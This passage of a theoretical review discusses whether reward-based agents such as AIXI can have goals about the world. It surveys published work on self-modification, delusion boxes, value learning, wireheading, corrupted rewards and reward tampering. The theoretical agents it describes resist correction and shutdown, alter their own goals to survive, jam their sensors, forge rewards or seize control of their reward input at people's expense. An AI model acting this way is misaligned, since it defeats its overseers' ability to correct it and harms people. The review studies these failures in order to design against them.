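\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_{1:k})\Big] \\
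\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_{1:k})\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}$ assumes that the agent's present policy will choose all its later actions, even if the agent modifies itself. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}$ assumes that each action will come from the policy the agent has when it acts. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step, while the other two agents score every step with their current utility function.

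Everitt and colleagues give the example of an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Its utility function is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on the example, suppose that good play earns 0.6 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent makes a good move now but also changes its utility function, it will have no reason to play well from the next step on. The three agents value their options as follows:

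| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Changes it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it expects to give every later step a utility of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal policy for such an agent. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its false utility. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly expects to keep playing well after the change, but it might modify itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. The realistic agent recognizes that its future self would play badly after the change, so it keeps its goal.

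Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code, perhaps to run faster, but not in a way that makes it worse at achieving its goal. Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents. The new theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties. The theorem applies only to situations the agent reaches, since the agent may adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that never arise.

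These results largely settle the dispute between Dewey and Welch. The machine Welch described is hedonistic, while Dewey's machine judges futures by its present utility function. Both are possible, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis needs only Dewey's. That machine must also be realistic, because an ignorant agent has the right goal but may lose it through carelessness. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed with a dualistic view of the world, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant.

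However, the theorem doesn't show that the agent's goal is about the world. The chess agent's original utility function is its reward, so a realistic version could still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule this out. A realistic reward maximizer would protect the goal of maximizing reward as firmly as a realistic diamond maximizer would protect its own goal. To pursue a goal about the world, an agent therefore needs both a utility function about the world and a realistic way of using it.

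A realistic agent creates serious engineering problems for its designers. If they give it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they want it to learn its goal gradually, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility. These problems arise because the agent holds on to its goal so firmly, but the orthogonality thesis requires an agent that does this.

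### When changing the goal serves the goal

Miller and colleagues argue that some agents would have good reason to change their own utility functions. They imagine a paperclip maximizer that expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can verify the change.

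Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of surviving with its original goal and would then make a million paperclips. With the mixed goal, it has a 90% chance of surviving but would then make only 400,000. It can expect 100,000 paperclips if it keeps the original goal and 360,000 if it changes, so changing serves the original goal better. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

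This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's percepts don't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption is false if people can read the agent's utility function and treat the agent differently as a result.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, because whether an agent changes its goal depends on its intelligence. The counterexamples apply only to their strong version of the thesis, which says that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. (This is not the same as Yudkowsky's strong version.) Their weak version says only that for more or less any combination of intelligence level and final goal, there is some environment where the two are compatible. They say the full thesis holds if the agent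 is by far the most powerful in its environment. If it faces many rivals of similar power, it may have to give up almost all of its original goal to survive, and the surviving agents may end up wanting nearly the same things.

This argument doesn't refute an existence proof, which needs only one suitable environment. Its example also assumes that the agent starts with a goal about the external world, since the agent changes its utility function to get more paperclips. The argument is a better reason not to expect every goal to last.

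### Agents whose code the environment can change

In the cases so far, only the agent could change its code, but Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite. The code is stored in the inner environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. At each step, the agent outputs a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposed next version of its own code. The environment then sends back the code that will actually run next and an observation, which passes through the box.

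"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" introduces a survival agent to compare agents in this setting. Its utility is 1 if its current code is identical to its original code and 0 otherwise. Setting the delusion box to show something pleasant doesn't help this agent, because its utility depends on the code itself.

According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In one such environment, action 1 is safe, but action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful.

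Statement 6 compares the survival agent with the reward-seeking agent, which can use its delusion box to set its reward to 1. Ring and Orseau consider a special case with two conditions. First, the environment can leave the reward-seeker's code alone or replace it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and programs the box to output zeros. Second, the part of the percept that doesn't contain the reward has room for everything the inner environment sends, so the agent can fake its reward without losing any information about the world.

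Under these conditions, the optimal reward-seeker gets a reward of 1 at every step when its code is intact, and a simpleton gets 0. Each agent's total utility is therefore the number of steps its original code survives. If the code lasts 900 of the next 1,000 steps, both get 900. They plan equally far ahead, so they rank every future the same way and behave identically.

The argument depends heavily on the first condition. Suppose the environment could also replace the agent's code with a faster version that still set the reward to 1. The survival agent would resist, because its utility depends on keeping its exact original code, but the reward-seeker would have no reason to. The two agents therefore have different goals, even though they behave the same in the special case. The argument is also about optimal agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable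 to expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but they don't prove this.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because using the box prevents them from seeing threats to their code. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might instead pursue its goal without the box if that were safe enough.

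Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeker is not equivalent to a survival agent. The argument uses a simpler version of the knowledge-seeker that gets a utility of 1 whenever its input differs from what it predicted. For this agent, survival is only a means to its goal. It has to keep its code, because Ring and Orseau assume that a modified agent would receive only predictable inputs. But keeping its code isn't enough, since an intelligent agent in a dull environment may learn nothing new.

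An agent with a utility function about diamonds could survive for a thousand years without making one, so intact code doesn't guarantee success. The agent also doesn't always need to survive to succeed, since a factory could go on making diamonds without it.

### Memories that the environment can change

An embedded agent can't fully trust its memory either. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that something had altered its record of past actions and observations. Sometimes it could, because a record containing an action that the agent's policy would never have chosen must be false.

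An environment could forge an agent's record so that every action in it is one the agent would have chosen. For example, it could let the agent act for ten steps, erase the last five, change one remaining observation and continue from there. A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can deceive a reward-seeker infinitely often even if it has a clock. In some environments the reward-seeker eventually stops exploring, which makes its behaviour predictable enough to forge. They argue that the knowledge-seeker is safer because its behaviour never becomes predictable in this way.

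This is a problem for Dewey's proposal, which relies on the history to reveal any tampering. If a physical agent applied its utility function to whatever history its memory would contain at the end, it could write itself a false history in which it succeeded without tampering. To avoid this, it should treat its memory as evidence about the world, just as it treats a camera image. It would then predict that forging a memory of making diamonds would not produce any diamonds. Someone else could still deceive it about the past, but this would give it false beliefs without changing what it wants.

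### Agents computed by their environment

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the external computer as well. The environment now runs the agent's code, so it also determines how much time and memory the agent gets. The agent is a block of memory in a larger machine, and nothing marks some of its bits as actions and others as percepts. If $\pi_t$ is the content of the block at step $t$, the value of a sequence of contents is

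$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next content, $\gamma_t$ is a discount weight, and $u$ is a utility function. Unlike AIXI's formula, which takes a maximum at every step, this one has none, because the environment computes everything after the start. The only choice is the initial content $\pi_1$. The best agent is the program with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$ among all programs up to some fixed length.

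The utility function $u$ depends on the sequence of block contents, but Orseau and Ring show that it can cover much more of the environment. After the first step, $\pi_t$ is just the part of the environment that $u$ scores, and that part can be the whole environment. In the Game of Life, for example, $u$ could be based on the number of live cells on the entire grid. It could also be 1 for as long as a certain pattern in the agent, its "heart", survives gliders from outside. The designer can choose $u$ freely, so the goal can be about any part of the world, including the agent's own hardware.

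Orseau and Ring note, however, that the best initial program doesn't necessarily contain $u$ in any form. If the surest way to fill the grid with live cells is a simple pattern that spreads by itself, the formula will select that pattern. The goal then belongs to the person who chose the program, just as AIXI could achieve its ends by designing a machine with no goal of its own. In a complicated world, the best program might well have to be intelligent and represent the goal, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

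Critics have also found the framework too general. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) praises it because it can express any way of embedding an agent, but concludes that it assumes too little to be the basis of a solution. For the same reason, Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau replies in the interview that people should blame the real world for this difficulty, not the framework. The framework also doesn't tell an agent how to reason about its future selves. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who show that a naive agent might put off an important task forever.

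### Versions of AIXI that can model themselves

A different line of work keeps more of AIXI's structure. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of it. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a kind of oracle that could remove this obstacle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With such an oracle, a predictor could model an environment that contains it.

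*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. These include environments that contain other agents just as powerful. But each hypothesis still takes the agent's actions as an outside input and doesn't have to explain them. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because a program can approximate it increasingly well over time. They consider its main limitation to be its unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would approach improving itself.

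The most direct way to include the actions is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and prove that its predictions can fail even in a trivial environment that always repeats the agent's last action back to it. Their proof depends on an especially unfortunate sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. They also show that rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

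*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines this idea with a reflective oracle. For example, a robot might be cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in one room flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into the room, because each time it would plan to behave properly. Wyeth's agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so it can learn that it loses control there. But even if the agent were an excellent swimmer and wanted to reach another island, it might never jump into the water, because it isn't certain that it would choose to swim. Wyeth tried to prove that the agent acts almost optimally if it trusts itself enough, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

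*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops self-prediction further. Its agents consider models of the whole universe, each describing the agent, its surroundings and how both change. An agent can then treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the universe. For example, two identical agents might play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An embedded agent can expect its twin to make the same choice, so it cooperates, whereas an agent that considers itself separate from the world will betray its twin.

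It cooperates because cooperating brings it more reward. Wyeth's agent and reflective AIXI also add up the rewards in their percepts. These theories change what the agent believes about itself, but its goal remains percept-directed. As with AIXI, the designer can change the task only by changing what the agent gets rewarded for.

It may be possible to replace the reward with a utility function that scores hypotheses about whole universes. This seems natural, since the function could count every diamond, including any made from the agent's own computer. But the designer would again need a rule for finding diamonds in universes described in unfamiliar terms. A second problem is that, as Wyeth points out, an agent inside a universe with limited computing power must itself be limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing". This problem arises whether the agent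 wants reward or diamonds, so it is no reason to think world-directed goals in particular are impossible.

### Goals about which computations run

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses about computations and physical states, without first dividing the world into an agent and an environment. Different hypotheses can describe the physical states in completely different terms. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations a given universe runs. The agent is itself a computation, so it can use this operation to find itself in the universe.

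The theory can't use ordinary probabilities, because an agent that already knew the result of every computation couldn't meaningfully ask which computations the universe was running. It instead uses infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can leave some probabilities unspecified, and the agent plans for the worst case its hypothesis allows.

The agent's goal depends on which computations the universe runs and what their results are. No input channel carries a reward, so the agent can't achieve its goal just by receiving the right percepts. A designer can choose from a wide range of goals, but they must all obey the monotonicity principle, which says roughly that running more computations can never make the universe worse. An agent therefore couldn't prefer an idle computer to one simulating a mind in pain. Kosoy regards the apparent conflict between this principle and human preferences as the strongest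 objection to the theory. The goal of making diamonds raises a different difficulty, since the designer would first have to specify which computations a universe runs when it contains a diamond.

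## Using reward as evidence about a goal

A designer who replaces reward with a utility function has to specify the goal in advance. A teacher with a reward button can skip this step, because people can often recognize a good result without being able to define one. Several researchers have therefore proposed keeping the reward signal but having the agent treat it as information about what to value, instead of valuing the reward itself.

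*Superintelligence 21*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares a reinforcement learner with a value learner, using the example of an AI whose owner sometimes says "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to get the owner to say the word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat the word as a clue to what the owner values. The value learner might do something it didn't expect the owner to call friendly, if the values it had learned supported doing so.

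### Dewey's value learner

Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in *Learning What to Value*, alongside the agent with a fixed utility function. The value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions, and the history determines how probable each one is. It chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}\, a_k) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

where $P(u \mid h)$ is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function, given the complete history $h$.

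Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to a candidate utility function that counts diamonds and 0.3 to one that counts stamps. It has time to make ten items. If it makes ten diamonds without asking its teacher, its expected utility is 7. If asking takes as long as making one item, the agent can ask first and then make nine of the right item, for an expected utility of 9, so it has a reason to ask.

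One might worry that the agent would look for evidence that its goal was something easy. Dewey's answer is that an agent whose beliefs obey probability theory can't steer what it learns. For any policy $\pi$, the average probability that the agent will end up giving to $u$ is

$$\sum_h P_\pi(h)\, P(u \mid h) = \sum_h P_\pi(u, h) = P(u).$$

The agent in the example may become certain that it should make stamps, but no plan can raise the probability of that goal above 0.3 on average. Everitt and Hutter relate this property to the "conservation of expected ethics", a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015).

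The equation assumes that the agent's actions can't change which utility function is right. If the right goal is whatever the teacher wants at the end of the year, the agent could spend the year persuading the teacher to want stamps. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents whose values are not fixed, and this simple argument would not cover them.

The agent must also use the same probability distribution to predict its percepts and to draw conclusions from them. Dewey's formula doesn't enforce this, because a designer could write the rule for $P(u \mid h)$ separately. For example, the rule might make the agent certain that its goal is stamps whenever it hears the teacher say "stamps". An agent that could play a recording of the teacher could then make itself certain of that goal at will.

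If both conditions hold, the value learner fits the earlier construction in which the utility of a history is the expected score of the world. The only difference is that the agent is unsure which score is right, as well as what the world is like. Forged praise doesn't increase its expected utility, for the same reason a taped photograph doesn't.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a value learner that learns from an ordinary reward signal. For simplicity, their agent takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state $s$, which includes the condition of the agent's own sensors. A principal, such as a chess judge, has the true utility function $u^*$ and gives the state an inner reward:

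$$\check r = u^*(s), \qquad r = d_s(\check r)$$

The agent sees only the observed reward $r$. The self-delusion function $d_s$ represents whatever the agent has done to its sensors. If the sensors are accurate, $r$ equals $\check r$, but if the agent has fixed them to read 1, $r$ is 1 whatever the judge thinks. The function is Ring and Orseau's delusion box applied only to the reward.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ contains its predictions about which state an action will lead to and what reward it will see there. $C$ contains its beliefs about the true utility function. When it sees a reward, it assumes that the reward is honest and rules out every utility function that would have given that state a different value. It values an action as follows:

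$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

Without a further restriction, this agent is no better than a reward maximizer. Every utility function consistent with the observation gives the state a value of $r$, so the average value is also $r$, and the agent gets the highest value by jamming its sensors.

Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only "consistency-preserving" actions. For every state the action might lead to and every possible reward, the two sets of beliefs must agree:

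$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Here $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. An agent that has jammed its reward at 1 can predict that it will see a 1, but it can't be as sure that the judge would approve unless every utility function it considers possible gives the resulting state a 1.

Their theorem is that, under this restriction, the value of an action reduces to

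$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

The agent judges each state by its current beliefs about the true utility function rather than by the observed reward, because no permitted action can shift those beliefs on average. It can still learn from the reward it actually sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't make you think there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

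### An honest action and a deluding one

In an example adapted from Everitt and Hutter, an agent is playing chess and thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the judge wants it to win and a 1/3 chance that the judge wants it to lose. It can keep its sensors accurate and the game level, or it can lose on purpose and tamper with its sensors so that its reward is always 1. A level game has utility 0 whichever result the judge wants. A loss has utility −1 if the judge wants the agent to win and 1 if the judge wants it to lose.

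| | Level game, honest sensors | Deliberate loss, reward jammed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the agent expects to see | 0 | 1 |
| Later belief that the judge wants a loss | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value without the restriction | 0 | 1 |
| $B$: probability of seeing a 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $C$: probability that the state deserves a 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Meets the restriction? | Yes | No |

The unrestricted agent loses the game and jams its sensors, because the false reward would convince it that losing was the goal. The restricted agent can't do this. Losing with unjammed sensors has a value of $\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13$, so it keeps the game level.

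The unrestricted agent goes wrong because it treats a reward as accurate even when it predicted that its own tampering would produce that reward. An agent that used its knowledge of the jammed sensor would learn nothing from a reward of 1. It would still think there was only a 1/3 chance that the judge wanted a loss, so it would value the deluding action at −1/3 and reject it even without a restriction. Everitt and Hutter consider this design and think it would probably solve the wireheading problem directly, but they fear that designers couldn't specify how each state distorts the reward. That is a serious practical problem, but an existence proof can stipulate the distortion.

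### What the designer has to supply

The designer of the restricted agent has to supply the predictions $B$, as for many reinforcement learners, and a prior $C(u)$ over a class of utility functions. $B$ and $C$ must agree about rewards in states where the sensors are accurate. The designer doesn't need a list of actions that count as tampering, or a way to tell from the agent's model whether the agent has tampered.

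Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating the prior from $B$ in a few states where the designer is sure the sensors are accurate. They tried this in a toy world with 20 states, ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, and two well-chosen states with accurate sensors were enough. A reward maximizer in the same world always fixed its sensor readings at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with accurate sensors.

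The restriction doesn't exclude all tampering. If the chess agent had thought the judge equally likely to want a win or a loss, it could have lost on purpose while its sensor swapped 1 and −1. Both rewards would have been as likely as before, but the agent would have learned the opposite of the truth. It would have had no incentive to do this, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't delude itself without one.

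A realistic agent would have a reason to stop itself from learning if we tried to avoid the restriction by having it always maximize its current estimate of the utility function.

Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend their theorem to agents that take many actions. They also ask whether one can find simplicity-weighted priors for $B$ and $C$ that agree closely enough. Until somebody does, value reinforcement learning is not a complete theory of a universal agent. Ontology identification also remains a problem, because the utility functions apply to states in the agent's model.

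### Whether different teachers give the agent different goals

Two untrained value learners can be identical even if one is about to enter a paperclip factory and the other a stamp factory. The same is true of copies of AIXI, which suggested that they all had one goal. One could likewise say that all value learners have one goal, which is to satisfy their principal's utility function.

Suppose a lever makes an inspector reward stamps instead of paperclips. AIXI pulls the lever if stamps would earn more reward. A value learner that has become sure the true utility function counts paperclips, and knows the lever affects only the inspector's rewards, leaves it alone because pulling it would mean fewer paperclips. However, the value learner would switch to stamps if it got good evidence that it had misunderstood the inspector, whereas an agent with paperclips as its final goal wouldn't care what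 the inspector had meant.

Either way, the goal can be about the world, since the agent may fail to satisfy the principal's utility function without finding out. A designer who wants a particular final goal can assign probability 1 to the utility function for that goal. The value learner then becomes an ordinary utility maximizer, so replacing the earlier designs with value learners does not weaken the orthogonality thesis.

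### When the evidence may be corrupt

A value learner can have the right sort of goal and still learn the wrong values. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a model where every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. In a corrupt state, the two may differ. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

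"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves a no-free-lunch theorem. If any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, then every world has a mirror world in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$ and the corruption changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. If its behaviour earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other. Measured in true reward, every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

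The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether it should stand in the shower or bake cakes, because the reward for either might be corrupt.

A second theorem makes the agent's task easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues compare a standard reward maximizer with an agent that maximizes expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Under these assumptions, both can still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, each can lose 0.99 reward per step in the long run.

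The second agent fails because, after it has seen every state, its prior usually makes one of them look best. Another world would have produced the same observations but given that state the lowest true reward. The agent stays in that state in both worlds because it cannot tell which world it is in.

The two agents fail for different reasons, though. If someone proved to them that the shower's reward was corrupt, the second agent would leave and the reward maximizer would stay. The theorem shows that an agent may be unable to learn a goal from reward alone, but it doesn't rule out an agent having a goal other than reward.

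In standard reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reward against evidence from other states. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a state's reward from other states, as when the robot asks somebody in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most two states are corrupt, reports from five different states are enough to identify the true reward, because at least three must be correct. In general, with at most $q$ corrupt states, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. Its average regret per step then goes to zero.

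They apply this condition to several sources of evidence. Stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere, and people can evaluate a situation carefully once the agent is back in a safe laboratory. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices are mostly evidence about nearby states. In one of their examples, an agent consistently misperceives what a person does in one state, concludes that the person likes being there, and stays.

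The condition is designed for sensory errors, which depend on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about. But a widely shared prejudice could corrupt most stories about a subject, and a majority vote would then give the wrong answer.

An agent without better evidence can limit the damage from corrupt rewards by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the agent loses no more than about 0.06 per step. This makes the agent safer without changing its goal.

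### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on reward tampering distinguishes two problems. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the program that calculates its reward, or the feedback that trains this program, for example by rewriting the scoring code. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information about the world, for example by taping a photograph over a camera lens.

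They analyse both using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. A path shows only that the agent might have such a reason, since the influence could turn out to be useless.

To illustrate the first problem, they use a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the robot's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Meeting the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles lets the robot change the function itself. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

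| How the robot evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both |
| By its current reward function, allowing for later changes to the function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| By the user's intended function, which it tries to learn | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

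The second and third designs correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents in the earlier work on self-modification. The fourth is a value learner. In its diagram, the user's feedback affects the reward only by informing the robot's later actions, so the robot's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This holds only if the feedback has no other effect on the world, carries no other useful information and does not enter into the reward itself. Even then, the robot might go too far, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

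The value learner also needs a rule connecting the feedback to the intended function. The designer has to supply this rule, because the learner never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn it from experience. A rule that assumes a sensible user may not fit feedback the robot has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the robot instead predict what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and waiting there. The robot then maximizes this predicted function, whatever has happened to the real one.

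Protecting the reward function doesn't protect its inputs. Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that preventing tampering with both requires combining designs, and they cite Hibbard's model-based utility functions as one way to address input tampering.

### Why past rewards can't settle the goal

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that even perfectly accurate rewards would leave an agent unsure what it should maximize. Cohen and Hutter give a short version in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and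 the number the camera saw.

To test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will reject the box hypothesis and try to control what the camera sees. It will then have a reason to use ever more energy to guard the camera, including energy that people need to live.

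Whether the test is worthwhile depends partly on how many steps remain. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, while controlling the camera would earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true. The agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and the test takes one step, which earns no reward. With 1,000 steps left, honest work earns 600, while testing first earns an expected $999 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6)$, or about 639. With five steps left, honest work earns 3 and testing first earns an expected 2.56.

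In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the six assumptions behind the argument and discusses cases where some of them would fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A narrow system that never has to work out a new task |
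| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | An agent that someone has deliberately designed to plan differently |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis | A chess program |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent in a sealed room, such as BoMAI |
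| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent only slightly more capable than its opponents |

The third assumption matters most for whether the agent's goal is about the world. Cohen thinks a chess program would never consider interfering with its reward, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that scores the game. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers would simplify its hypothesis much less by leaving them out.

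A universal agent's preference for simpler programs may not keep it from running the test. In the example above, an agent with 1,000 steps left should run the test if the camera hypothesis has a probability above about 0.15%. If the camera program were ten bits longer than the box program, its probability would be about 0.1%, which is slightly too low. But each extra bit only doubles the number of remaining steps needed to make the test worthwhile, so an agent that plans far enough ahead would still run it.

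An interviewer suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that a slightly amended camera hypothesis would still fit the evidence, with the reward being what the camera sees unless someone presses the "doesn't count" button. Enough such complications might make the agent ignore the camera hypothesis, and Cohen would like to see research on this. Cohen is more doubtful about using other advanced agents as guards, because they would want control of their own rewards and the agent could offer to arrange it.

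Another objection, which concerns trained models, is that training a system with reward needn't make reward its goal. Cohen answers that an agent that has to learn new tasks as it goes must treat some observations as evidence about its goal, and could interfere with those observations.

This answer would extend the argument to value learners, but whether it works depends on how the agent interprets its evidence. Suppose the box shows 0.2, the paper shows 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1. A reward maximizer would learn how to get more reward. A value learner that assumed every reward correctly reflected its goal would conclude that its goal is a high camera reading, if that was one of its candidate goals. But a value learner that understood how paper blocks a camera would learn nothing about its goal, because it would have expected a reward of 1 whichever candidate goal was right.

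Everitt and Hutter's restriction would forbid the test unless the agent were already certain that the camera reading was what mattered, but it would not determine how much weight the agent should give that candidate. The box and the camera agree in every state with honest sensors, so a designer who calculated the prior from such states couldn't determine how to divide the weight between them.

Collecting all the evidence in advance has the same limitation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer's true reward function as a random variable unknown to the agent. The agent maximizes a proxy for it, which can be derived from the designer's choices between pairs of partial trajectories. If the box and the camera agreed in all those trajectories, the choices would fit both goals equally well.

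A designer can prevent the agent from adopting a high camera reading as its goal by leaving that goal out of the candidate utility functions. If all the remaining candidates are about the world, the rewards can only help the agent choose among them. The agent's goal is then about the world because the designer chose those candidates and the rule that connects them to the evidence, not because of the reward signal.

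## Humans and trained AI systems as examples

Our brains learn partly from an internal reward signal, and we know the world only through our senses, so our situation is somewhat like AIXI's. Nobody gave us a list of candidate utility functions. If people still want things outside their own inputs, and want them for their own sake, then an agent shaped by reward can have goals about the external world.

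### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is close to a delusion box for people. Scientists float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, but while you are in the tank you believe they are real. Everyone else can plug in too, so you needn't stay outside to look after them. Nozick thought we would have good reason to refuse, mainly because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

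Someone whose goals concern only their own percepts should agree to enter an experience machine, since it can supply whatever percepts they like best. Refusing is therefore evidence of a goal that percepts alone can't satisfy.

The strength of this evidence depends on why people refuse. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and to say whether they would leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. About half chose to stay when they were told nothing about their real lives, or that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Some of the reluctance in Nozick's version may therefore be attachment to a familiar life. Still, about half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to give up the only life they remembered for one whose main known attraction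 was that it was real.

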